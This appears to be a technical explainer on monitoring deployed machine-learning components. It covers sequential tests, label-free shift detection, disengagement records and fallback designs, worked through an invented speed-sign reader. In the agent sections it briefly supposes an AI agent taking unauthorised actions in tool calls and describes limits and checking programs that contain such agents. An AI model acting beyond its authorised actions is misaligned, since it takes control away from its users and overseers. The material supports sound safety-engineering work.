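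Developers could get the correct answers from a survey van that photographs every sign in the region once a quarter, but the answers would arrive up to three months late. If the failure rate rises to 5 in 1,000, the fleet makes 200 dangerous misreadings a day. Suppose the developers need six days' worth of labels to notice the rise. The fleet would make 1,200 dangerous misreadings before they noticed if the labels arrived immediately, and 19,200 if the labels arrived 90 days late.

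Some outcomes also become known sooner than others. A borrower can default on a five-year loan after three months but rarely repays it in full that soon, so defaults are over-represented among loans with known outcomes. A lender can avoid this bias by comparing groups of loans at the same age. But it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them as an experiment.

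#### Corrections by users

Drivers who override the sign reader provide evidence of its errors without extra labelling, but the number of overrides can also change for other reasons. Suppose that in 100,000 signs, drivers override 60 of 100 dangerous misreadings, plus 300 correct readings where they want to drive more slowly. If dangerous misreadings rise fivefold to 500 and drivers still catch 60% of them, overrides rise only 67%, from 360 to 600. If drivers have meanwhile come to trust the system and catch only 10%, overrides fall to 350.

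Surveys have a similar weakness. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected most users to ignore pop-up questions and only unhappy users to answer. Developers can use an audit to measure what share of failures users correct, but they have to repeat it because that share changes.

#### Estimates from unlabelled data

If a component's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so developers could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence on unlabelled signs. They can also watch how often it gives each answer. A sudden doubling in the share of signs it reads as 80 is worth investigating, though the cars may just have moved to faster roads. Both methods take little effort, but they depend on assumptions that developers cannot check with unlabelled data alone.

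### A test that allows daily looks

Once labels arrive every day, the developers will want to check them every day. If they ran an ordinary statistical test on each day's signs, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, they would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days. A *sequential test* keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often they check and however long they continue.

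The simplest version compares two possible failure rates. Suppose the sign reader's rate was 1 in 1,000 and the developers want to detect a rise to 5 in 1,000. They start with a ratio of 1 and update it after every labelled sign:

- a dangerous failure is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.005/0.001 = 5;
- any other reading is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.

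They raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 100. If the error rate is still 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, just as someone who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same result, known as Ville's inequality, to limit false alarms in a more general test.

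Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A dangerous failure adds ln 5 = 1.609, any other reading subtracts 0.00401, and the alarm is at ln 100 = 4.605. At a true rate of 5 in 1,000, the average gain per sign is

0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 ≈ 0.00405

Dividing 4.605 by this gain gives about 1,136 signs, or 5.7 days at 200 labels a day.

That standard estimate is a little too low, because the ratio jumps fivefold at the failure that triggers the alarm and usually ends up well above 100. With the jump included, the average is about 1,285 signs, or 6.4 days. The jump also makes the test stricter than necessary, with a false-alarm chance of only about 0.6%. Lowering the alarm level from 100 to 59 raises that chance to the permitted 1% and cuts the average to about 1,150 signs, or just under six days.

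With the alarm at 100, the rule is simple enough to print on a card:

| Dangerous failures found | Alarm if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58 signs |
| 4 | 460 signs |
| 5 | 862 signs |
| 6 | 1,265 signs |

#### Late and small changes

These averages assume that the higher rate was present from the first audited sign. If the component instead works as before for 30 days, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.0024 per sign and reaches about −14 after 6,000 signs. When the rate then rises, the test needs about 18 extra days just to bring the logarithm back to zero.

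Prinster and colleagues handle late changes with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new test at every observation and adds up all the ratios. This sum will eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of 20,000, false alarms are on average at least 20,000 signs apart, or 100 days at 200 labels a day. After a rise to 5 in 1,000, the alarm comes within 13 days on average, no matter when the rise begins. Developers who expect to run a monitor for years will probably prefer this to a test that takes longer to detect a rise the longer the component has worked well.

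The test can miss a smaller rise entirely. At any rate below about 2.5 failures in 1,000, including 2 in 1,000, which is twice the target, the average change per sign is negative and the ratio drifts away from the alarm. A test designed to detect 2 in 1,000 would need about 12,500 signs on average, or two months of audits. The developers therefore have to decide in advance how large a rise they must catch. Many of the workshop participants lacked this threshold.

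Both tests also assume that failures are independent. Three sampled pictures of the same vandalised sign would be enough to trigger an alarm within the first 58 signs. Reviewers can prevent this by auditing each physical sign at most once a week.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose a bank has scored a set of loan applications and granted the loans. If the economy grows, 3% of the borrowers will default, but if a recession begins a month later, 9% will. Any estimate of the default rate calculated only from the applications and scores is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 3 percentage points in one of them. Scoring more applications would not lower this minimum error.

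For any component, a given set of inputs and outputs is consistent with every output being correct and with every output being wrong. Without labels, or an assumption that rules out one of these cases, nobody can tell whether accuracy is 100% or 0%. Pouget and colleagues accept that no one can ensure that estimated probabilities of being right are calibrated on both old and new data without specific assumptions about how the two differ.

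The most common assumption is that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for each input stays the same. The sign reader misread 8% of its test signs in heavy rain and about 1.7% of the others. If the share of signs seen in heavy rain rises from 5% to 20%, the estimated error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.9%. This estimate requires no new labels, but it will be wrong if this winter's rain comes with low sun that the test did not include.

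Such assumptions are often reasonable, and a bank that refused to make any would be unable to detect decline for months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* argues that a combination of statistical proxies can reliably detect decline in financial systems, but it also describes kinds of decline that cannot be detected without labels. A plan that relies on proxies should list those kinds and include another way to check for them.

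### Detecting harmful changes with few or no labels

#### A second model that predicts errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor a component with a second model that estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be:

1. They train the second model on labelled data to predict the first model's errors.
2. On more labelled data, they choose a threshold above which the second model flags a prediction. At most a fifth of the flags may be false, and within that limit they catch as many large errors as possible.
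3. In operation, they track the share of predictions flagged.
4. They subtract the share of false flags seen in the labelled data, along with a margin for chance that stays valid at every moment, and raise an alarm if the result is clearly above its earlier level.

Suppose the second model flagged 10% of predictions before release, of which 8 percentage points were real errors and 2 were false flags. If it later flags 15%, at least 13 points must be real errors, provided false flags have not become more common. The guarantee against false alarms depends on this assumption. Haze that makes the second model doubt correct readings could produce the same 15%. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic tests, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly.

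The method can work even when the second model is quite poor. In tests on four data sets with thousands of artificial changes, the second model usually explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because each method was judged by the changes it would itself have detected with true labels.

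Results were weaker on real differences between places and years. Amoukou and colleagues trained classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied them to other states and to data up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The study counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed changes may have been trivial. Still, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the error rate has not risen, although an alarm is good evidence of a problem.

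#### A filter that has to be convinced

The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues tests whether a component's accuracy is lower on a user's unlabelled data than on the labelled test set. It uses signals such as the highest confidence score for each prediction to estimate the probability that the prediction is right, then compares the average probability for the two datasets. The test starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

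Suppose the estimated accuracy is 98% on the test set and 97.5% on the user's data. If the margin is 1 percentage point, the result is half a point inside it. With a standard error of 0.2 points for the difference, the user's data pass at the 1% significance level. With a standard error of 0.4 points, perhaps because the user supplied fewer pictures, the filter returns "inconclusive". An ordinary test for a difference would be more lenient with the smaller sample, because it would find no significant fall.

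Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on changes in time, place and population. On satellite pictures classified by land use, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%. That sensitivity is useful for a general classifier but far too low for the sign reader, where a rise in dangerous failures from 1 to 5 in 1,000 is a change of 0.4 percentage points. The false-alarm control also depends on how accurate the probabilities are on the user's data, so Pouget and colleagues recommend ongoing quality checks and a stricter margin.

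#### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The method of Prinster and colleagues needs correct answers as they arrive, but it can separate harmless changes from harmful ones. For every new case, it calculates the prediction's error and ranks it among the errors on earlier cases. The rank is expressed as a number p between 0 and 1, which is small if the prediction was unusually bad. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely.

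The method then bets on bad predictions, multiplying its stake by 1.5 − p for each prediction. A very bad prediction with p = 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and a very good one with p = 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. The sign reader's likelihood ratio is the same kind of bet, designed for one particular rise.

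On its own, this bet also wins when a change does no harm, such as a shift towards patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues therefore run a second bet on the inputs alone. When that one detects a change, they reweight the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs. If the main bet still keeps growing, then probably either the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work or the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In the first case both bets give an alarm, and in the second usually only the main one does.

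In one experiment, a change in the mix of people in a medical spending survey made predictions more reliable. The unweighted bet raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted bet detected harmful changes much faster than a sequential test that tracked how often prediction intervals missed the right answer. Both methods allowed a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

| Data | Cases until alarm, weighted bet | Cases until alarm, tracking misses |
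|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The betting test is faster partly because it uses the size of every error, whereas the other test records only whether the interval missed. These delays don't show how quickly anyone could detect dangerous misreadings, because the intervals in these experiments were designed to miss the right answer about one time in ten, while the sign reader fails dangerously about one time in a thousand.

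#### A few human labels and many machine labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the data and use people to correct it:

estimated error rate = rate by machine labels on the unaudited cases + (rate by human labels − rate by machine labels) on the audited cases

Suppose a larger vision model labels 10,000 signs and, by those labels, the sign reader got 1.5% of them wrong. On another 500 signs, human labels give an error rate of 2.4% and the larger model's labels give 1.6%. The estimated error rate is then 1.5% + 2.4% − 1.6% = 2.3%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the larger model is, provided the 500 signs are drawn at random from the same period. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the quality of the machine labels, which Zhang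 and colleagues consider the main advantage over methods without any human labels.

Inaccurate machine labels can still make the estimate worse. Suppose the sign reader fails dangerously on 1 sign in 1,000, the larger model recognises 80% of these failures, and unaudited signs are plentiful. If the larger model never flags a correct reading as a failure, the estimate needs about a fifth as many human labels as a plain audit to reach the same precision. If it also wrongly flags 1 sign in 1,000, the estimate becomes less precise than a plain audit with the same number of human labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the machine labels by an adjustable factor, which they set from past data. In this example, the best factor is about 0.44 and makes the variance 36% lower than in the plain audit.

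Their test, like that of Amoukou and colleagues, tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect late changes. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for 100 days and then jumps to 5 in 1,000, the running average takes another 100 days to reach 3 in 1,000. Restarting the test every month would help, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

### Reading field failure records

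Operators often have only a record of the failures that somebody noticed, not a random audit. The California self-driving records, which Pan and colleagues analyse, list 479 disengagements by four companies. Raw counts are a poor way to compare the companies because Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only about 98,000. The mileage is the *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

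Pan and colleagues model each company's monthly count as its mileage times a rate that grows or shrinks by a constant percentage each month. The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events are independent, which makes the variance equal to the mean. Real failures often come in clusters, for instance when a badly marked building site disrupts every car that passes it, and this pushes the variance above the mean. To measure the excess variance, they divide the squared difference between each month's observed and expected counts by the expected count. They then add up the results for all months and divide by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters.

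Suppose a company expects 10 disengagements a month and records 4, 16, 5 and 15. The squared differences from 10 are 36, 36, 25 and 25. Their sum divided by 10 is 12.2, and dividing that by 3 (four months minus one for the fitted rate) gives about 4. The variance is about four times what independent failures would produce, so the standard errors should be twice as large.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Excess variance | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
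|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

The ranges allow for the excess variance. Waymo's rate appears to be falling slightly without that correction, with an estimated trend nearly twice its standard error, but the corrected trend is indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justifies further monitoring but not a claim of progress, whereas the improvement at Cruise and Pony AI remains after the correction.

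The correction widens the ranges but doesn't explain the clusters. A company could also lower its rate by moving to easier roads or by telling its drivers to intervene less often, and the monthly totals would not show either change. Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes to the same count because crashes are rarer and more severe. A company that halved its disengagements while its crashes doubled would look safer in the combined total.

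#### Incidents without a denominator

The same reasoning applies to software agents, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles. If an agent took 12 unauthorised actions in 40,000 tool calls in March and 18 in 90,000 calls in April, its rate fell from 0.30 to 0.20 per 1,000 calls, even though the count rose.

Public reports of AI failures rarely include the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, a case decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. The case shows that this kind of failure can happen, so other airlines can test for it, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot was wrong once in 100 conversations or once in a million. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate error rates.

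Counts from incident databases are even harder to compare over time. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and a paper cited by Rao and colleagues found that each database applies its own criteria. Reports could double because there are more failures, more users or more news coverage. Companies also have little incentive to publish incidents, and privacy commitments to customers may prevent them from sharing logs.

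An operator can avoid these problems in its own records by logging use as carefully as failures. For the sign reader, the operator would record how many signs each software version encountered, in which weather and on which roads, and which physical sign was involved in each failure. If 30 cars misread the same sign, the record then contains 30 failures with one cause. Developers can use the number of failures to estimate the risk to drivers and the number of causes to decide what to repair.

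## Designing fallbacks and limits for errors no one foresaw

Audits and field records count failures after they happen. Before release, developers cannot give a defensible error rate for conditions they didn't foresee, but they can limit the harm an error in those conditions could cause. For example, a car that cannot exceed 50 km/h in a town will stay within that limit even if its sign reader misreads a sign as 80.

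Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states, as a design principle for aircraft, that the learned component may still contain surprises but the architecture around it keeps them from affecting safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that something has to enforce limits during operation because design work, testing and verification can't guarantee that a component will meet only situations its makers anticipated.

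Such limits may also stay valid after an update. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), putting a gate between a learned component and its actions is attractive because the safety argument covers the gate, so developers can retrain the component without repeating the argument. The paper warns that a widely used way of certifying the gate breaks the conditions for this. The type of gate also matters, since a speed cap stays valid after retraining but a monitor that reads a network's internal values has to be rebuilt.

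| Option | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on outputs | The size of an error's effect | Blocks some correct outputs |
| Narrower operating conditions | Exposure to poorly tested conditions | No service outside them |
| Simpler verified channel | Errors that the simple channel can recognise | Needless stops |
| Second independent source | Errors that only one source makes | Disagreements when the component is right |
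| Safe state | Harm after an alarm | Loss of service, and some systems have no safe state |
| Human review | Errors in the cases people see | Time, and too much trust in the machine |
| Gradual release | Harm before anyone notices a problem | Delay |

### Limits on outputs and conditions

Suppose the invented car raises its speed limit by at most 20 km/h after reading one sign, and needs a second sign or the driver's confirmation for more. If it is driving at 30 km/h and misreads a 30 sign as 80, it speeds up only to 50 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it becomes 2.8 times as long as at 30 km/h, instead of 7.1 times as long at 80 km/h. The cap limits the increase in speed whether the misreading comes from mud, a software bug or a cause nobody has imagined. It also makes the car slow to speed up when it leaves a village for a 100 km/h road.

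The cap only restricts increases in the limit, so it does not help when a car already driving at 80 misreads a 30 sign as 80. Correcting that error requires something that can lower the limit, such as a map.

Narrowing the operating conditions can turn an inadequate test result into an adequate one. With heavy rain at 20% of real use, the 99% bound on the sign reader's dangerous failures was about 0.0037, well above the target of 0.001. If the car ignores the sign reader in heavy rain, the 4,750 dry-weather tests, which had no dangerous failures, give a bound of 0.00097, which meets the target. The rain sensor need not be perfect, because even if it missed a fifth of the signs in heavy rain, only about 5% of the signs the component reads would be in heavy rain, the same share as in the test. However, the car has to manage without the component for up to a fifth of its signs.

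### A simpler channel that takes over

In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex component does the work, and a simpler one that engineers can verify can take over when needed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the drawbacks of this design in a driving simulator. Their simple channel uses a laser scanner and plain geometry. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which determines the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

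The researchers recorded a learned driving system's actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate the system failing to see it. They ran each combination ten times.

| Set-up | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the verified channel | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
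| With the verified channel and lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The verified channel prevented every collision but also stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. Adding lane positions from the learned system eliminated most of these stops. In a separate simulator, the verified channel reported obstacles to the route planner instead of braking immediately, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

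Safety standards normally forbid a safety channel from using learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is acceptable if the output neither feeds the function the channel protects nor depends on it. If the output feeds that function, a single fault can disable both the function and its protection. Lane detection meets their condition because it does not feed obstacle detection, the protected function. But in their experiment one network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so glare could plausibly corrupt both.

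Their guarantee excludes this case, along with sensor faults and moving obstacles. They also show that the exception raises the risk when both outputs are wrong. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash half the time and disables the safety channel half the time, while an unprotected missed obstacle causes a crash 80% of the time. If both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 50% with the strict safety channel, 70% with the safety channel that uses lane data and 90% with no safety channel.

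### Trigger, time, handover and return

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe a programming framework that lets a fast but unproven controller fly a drone and a slower, certified one take over. A switch works as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, a decision module checks whether the drone could leave its safe region before there is time to react.
2. If so, it hands control to the safe controller while there is still room to recover.
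3. The safe controller keeps the drone inside the safe region and steers it towards a smaller, safer one.
4. Once the drone is inside the smaller region, the fast controller takes over again.

The return condition is stricter than the trigger because a drone near a single shared boundary could switch back and forth at every check.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controller took over 109 times, and the fast controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. Desai and colleagues traced the crashes to handovers in which the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. The proof of safety assumed that each program would run on schedule, so the crashes do not contradict it. They do show how much a fallback depends on starting on time.

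The same problem can affect the invented car. Suppose it is travelling at 80 km/h when its camera detects a 50 km/h speed-limit sign 80 metres ahead. Braking gently to 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 75 metres. Now suppose the component misreads the sign. If the monitor takes one second to reject the reading and switching to the map takes another half-second, the car travels 33 metres before it starts braking and passes the sign at about 63 km/h. If the fallback is the driver, and she takes four seconds to notice the alarm and respond, the car passes the sign before she brakes.

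Engineers therefore have to check that

detection time + handover time + time the fallback needs < time until harm

The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. Stopping works for a taxiing aircraft or a car in an empty street, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. For the sign reader, a sudden drop to 30 on a motorway is no safer. A better fallback is to hold the current limit as a maximum, use the map's limit if it is lower, and ask the driver to take over.

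### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, apply these ideas to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from pictures taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines cross-track error as the sideways distance from the centreline to the aircraft's axis, and heading error as the angle between the centreline and that axis. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

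The system has two networks and a conventional fallback. About once a second, a runtime monitor checks a list of rules. For example, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump, and an aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing to the right for more than ten seconds. If the active network breaks a rule, the monitor switches to the other network if that one meets the requirements, and otherwise to the fallback. The switch can be gradual to avoid a jerk in the steering, and another rule limits how often the monitor may switch back and forth.

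He and Schumann used an analysis tool called SYSAI to find the conditions under which the networks worked. It chose the conditions for each simulated taxi run, concentrating on those near the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. One network did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m., and later in the afternoon the system effectively stopped working. Its training pictures were all taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The designers had not foreseen this failure, but once they knew about it, checking the time was enough to guard against it. The resulting rule allows operation only between 9:00 and 14:30, which still seems to include half an hour of the decline.

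The first network performed very well overall but failed when dirt on the lens covered certain parts of the picture. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it finds dirt in any of those parts.

The study measured the conditions in which the networks worked. It supports the choice of rules but does not show whether the fallback succeeds, because it does not report how many runway departures the switching prevented. The ten seconds in one rule may also be too long, since an aircraft rolling at 5 metres a second at an angle of 10° drifts almost 9 metres sideways in that time. Other rules base the choice of network on the cross-track error, which is itself a network's output, so a badly wrong estimate could lead to the wrong choice.

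*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports results for a guard on a similar system, TaxiNet. The guard checks for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany errors. It passed 9,125 of 11,108 pictures. The network chose the correct position out of five for 62.4% of all pictures and 65.8% of those that passed. For heading, which had three classes, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76%. These gains are modest, and about a third of the accepted positions were still wrong, although the paper notes that the network never confused left with right.

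After a failed check, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. In a mathematical model of the whole system, the guard lowered the probability of leaving the permitted area, and aborts were rare. But in the model, every picture has the same 17.9% chance of failing the check, even after a failure, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. If a shadow causes the first failure, it will probably still be there for the next two pictures, and the probability of an abort could be close to 17.9%.

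### A second source that fails for the same reason

Suppose the car also has a digital map of speed limits and uses the lower of the map's limit and the sign reader's. The sign reader gives too high a limit on 1 sign in 1,000 and the map on 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both limits are too high on 1 sign in 100,000.

Temporary signs at roadworks could easily break this independence. They are missing from the map, and the sign reader may have seen few of them in training. If 10% of the reader's dangerous failures also mislead the map, and the map is wrong on 1% of the rest, the joint probability is

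0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 1 in 9,000. The shared cause has made joint failures 11 times as frequent. It also determines which improvements are worthwhile.

| Share of the reader's failures that also mislead the map | Map's other errors | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

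Making the map ten times as accurate barely reduces joint failures, while removing nine-tenths of the shared causes cuts them by more than 80%. The developers would therefore do better to get daily roadworks data than to survey every road again.

However, they would struggle to measure the shared portion. As with the monitor's catch rate, they would need at least 44 of the reader's dangerous misreadings to show that the map is wrong on at most 10% of them, and the test contained none.

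According to *GURU* (2026), joint failures in nuclear digital control systems have come mainly from software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) points out that a hard demand can still defeat two different channels, and that nobody has fully solved how to derive each channel's target from the target for the pair. It also mentions a design in which a smaller classifier, simple enough to verify, takes over when the main one has low confidence. This could help with errors caused by the main network's complexity, but the same mud would affect the input to both classifiers, and the smaller one would not take over if the main one were confidently wrong.

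Software agents that check each other's work can also share errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same language model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail. They add that a checking stage with no new information only reprocesses the same evidence. If an agent books a flight, a checker that looks up the booking in the airline's records is therefore more useful than one that rereads the agent's summary.

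*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as further things that a component and its fallback may share. An assessor can ask what the car would do if each of these failed.

### When the fallback makes things worse

A fallback that is less accurate than the component can cause more errors than it prevents if it takes over too often. The invented monitor's three possible thresholds produced 260, 2,088 and 10,087 alarms in 100,000 signs. The table uses the error rates above to show how often the car would adopt too high a limit if it used only the map after each alarm.

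| Threshold | Misreadings missed | Map too high after a real alarm | Map too high after a false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Few alarms | 40 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 48.5 |
| Middle | 10 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 39.8 |
| Many alarms | 3 | 10.6 | 99.9 | 113.5 |

When the monitor raises many alarms, the car does worse than it would with no monitor, even though the monitor catches 97% of the misreadings. This is because the car keeps replacing correct readings with limits from a map that is wrong on 1 sign in 100. If the car instead used the lower of the two limits after each alarm, the last total would fall to about 14. Using the lower limit at every sign would reduce the total to 11 and require no monitor, but the car would then slow down wherever the map's limit was too low.

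All these totals assume that the monitor works as well on the road as it did in tests. Suppose 10 of the 100 misreadings happen in conditions where nobody tested the monitor, such as wet snow, and it catches none of them. It still catches 90% of the other 90, so it misses 9 of those. The total missed rises from 10 to 19, and the catch rate drops from 90% to 81%. If 30 of the 100 misreadings happened in untested conditions, the monitor would miss 37.

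The developers can reduce this risk by testing the monitor on conditions they held back while designing it, but some conditions will always be untested. A fallback that depends on a monitor is therefore a weaker defence against unforeseen errors than a limit that is always active. The 20 km/h cap applies to all 19 misreadings that the monitor missed. It prevents the largest jumps in speed, though not the misreadings themselves.

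### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many systems pass a case to a person when the component is unsure. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that the person will decide as well as they would have without the machine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

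The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each disease had its own standard treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without help and then six with an AI model's predictions. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see all the predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

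For diseases that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without help and 50% of the time after seeing the wrong prediction. Hiding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew that the model had abstained left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated, particularly if they had not used AI in their practice before. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

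The study favoured the machine in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real component would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, and would show some of its errors with high confidence. However, people may pay less attention to written cases in a survey than to real patients. The study doesn't give a catch rate that applies to road signs, but it is good evidence that a message such as "please check" can itself change people's decisions.

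The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. People act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A design that works in one hospital or control room therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

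Developers can measure the catch rate by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal queue. About 100 such cases are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Developers should count the two directions of error separately, because a review step that prevents needless braking but lets more speeding through would look good on average. Asking reviewers for their own reading before showing them the component's may also help, although it takes longer.

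### Ordinary limits for language-model agents

Developers can't list every mistake that an agent that books travel or edits files might make, but they can list the actions it is able to take. Pan and colleagues recommend defining the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. Its instructions may specify which tools it should use, but a separate program has to check each action against the tools, targets and spending limits authorised for the task.

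Suppose an AI travel agent can make at most 20 bookings a day, each costing no more than £500. Whatever goes wrong, it cannot spend more than £10,000 in a day. If every booking can be cancelled within 24 hours, and a person who checks them daily finds and cancels four-fifths of the wrong ones, the permanent loss is at most about £2,000, even on a day when every booking is wrong. Neither figure requires an estimate of the agent's error rate, but both exclude losses beyond the bookings themselves, such as the cost of a missed meeting.

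Making an action reversible helps only if someone notices the error in time and the reversal restores the earlier state. Developers can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email, so they could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, have the agent write drafts instead, or require a person to confirm each email before it is sent.

If the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, its user will probably start approving without reading. It makes more sense to let the agent take reversible actions within the spending limit on its own and require approval only for actions that are expensive or permanent. The request should show the action itself, such as the recipient and full text of an email, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

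Pan and colleagues also suggest responses that grow with the risk, from recording more detail to pausing, asking for confirmation, blocking the action, or isolating the system. An agent also needs stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, or it might keep retrying a failed payment. When one agent delegates work to another, the checking program should compare each important action with the user's original authorisation, because permissions can get distorted as agents summarise them for one another. To check whether the limits work, operators can measure the share of unsafe actions stopped before they had any outside effect, and the time taken to contain the others.

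### Releasing a component in steps

Even with good limits, the first months of use will probably bring surprises. Zhao and colleagues describe a practice of putting a system into service before the evidence is complete, restricting its use to keep the risk low, and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows.

Starting with a small fleet reduces harm without necessarily delaying detection. In the audit example, reviewers labelled 200 signs a day and needed about 6.4 days to notice a rise to 5 dangerous failures in 1,000 signs. That delay depends on the number of labels, not the number of cars. At 40 signs per car per day, 100 cars would have about 128 dangerous failures before the alarm, and 10,000 cars would have about 12,800.

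Small fleets take longer to encounter rare conditions. A condition that affects 1 sign in 100,000 would come up about once every 25 days among 100 cars, but four times a day among 10,000. A summer trial in one city would not include snow, however many cars took part. The rollout should therefore add new conditions as well as more cars, preferably in separate steps so that the developers can tell which change caused a problem.

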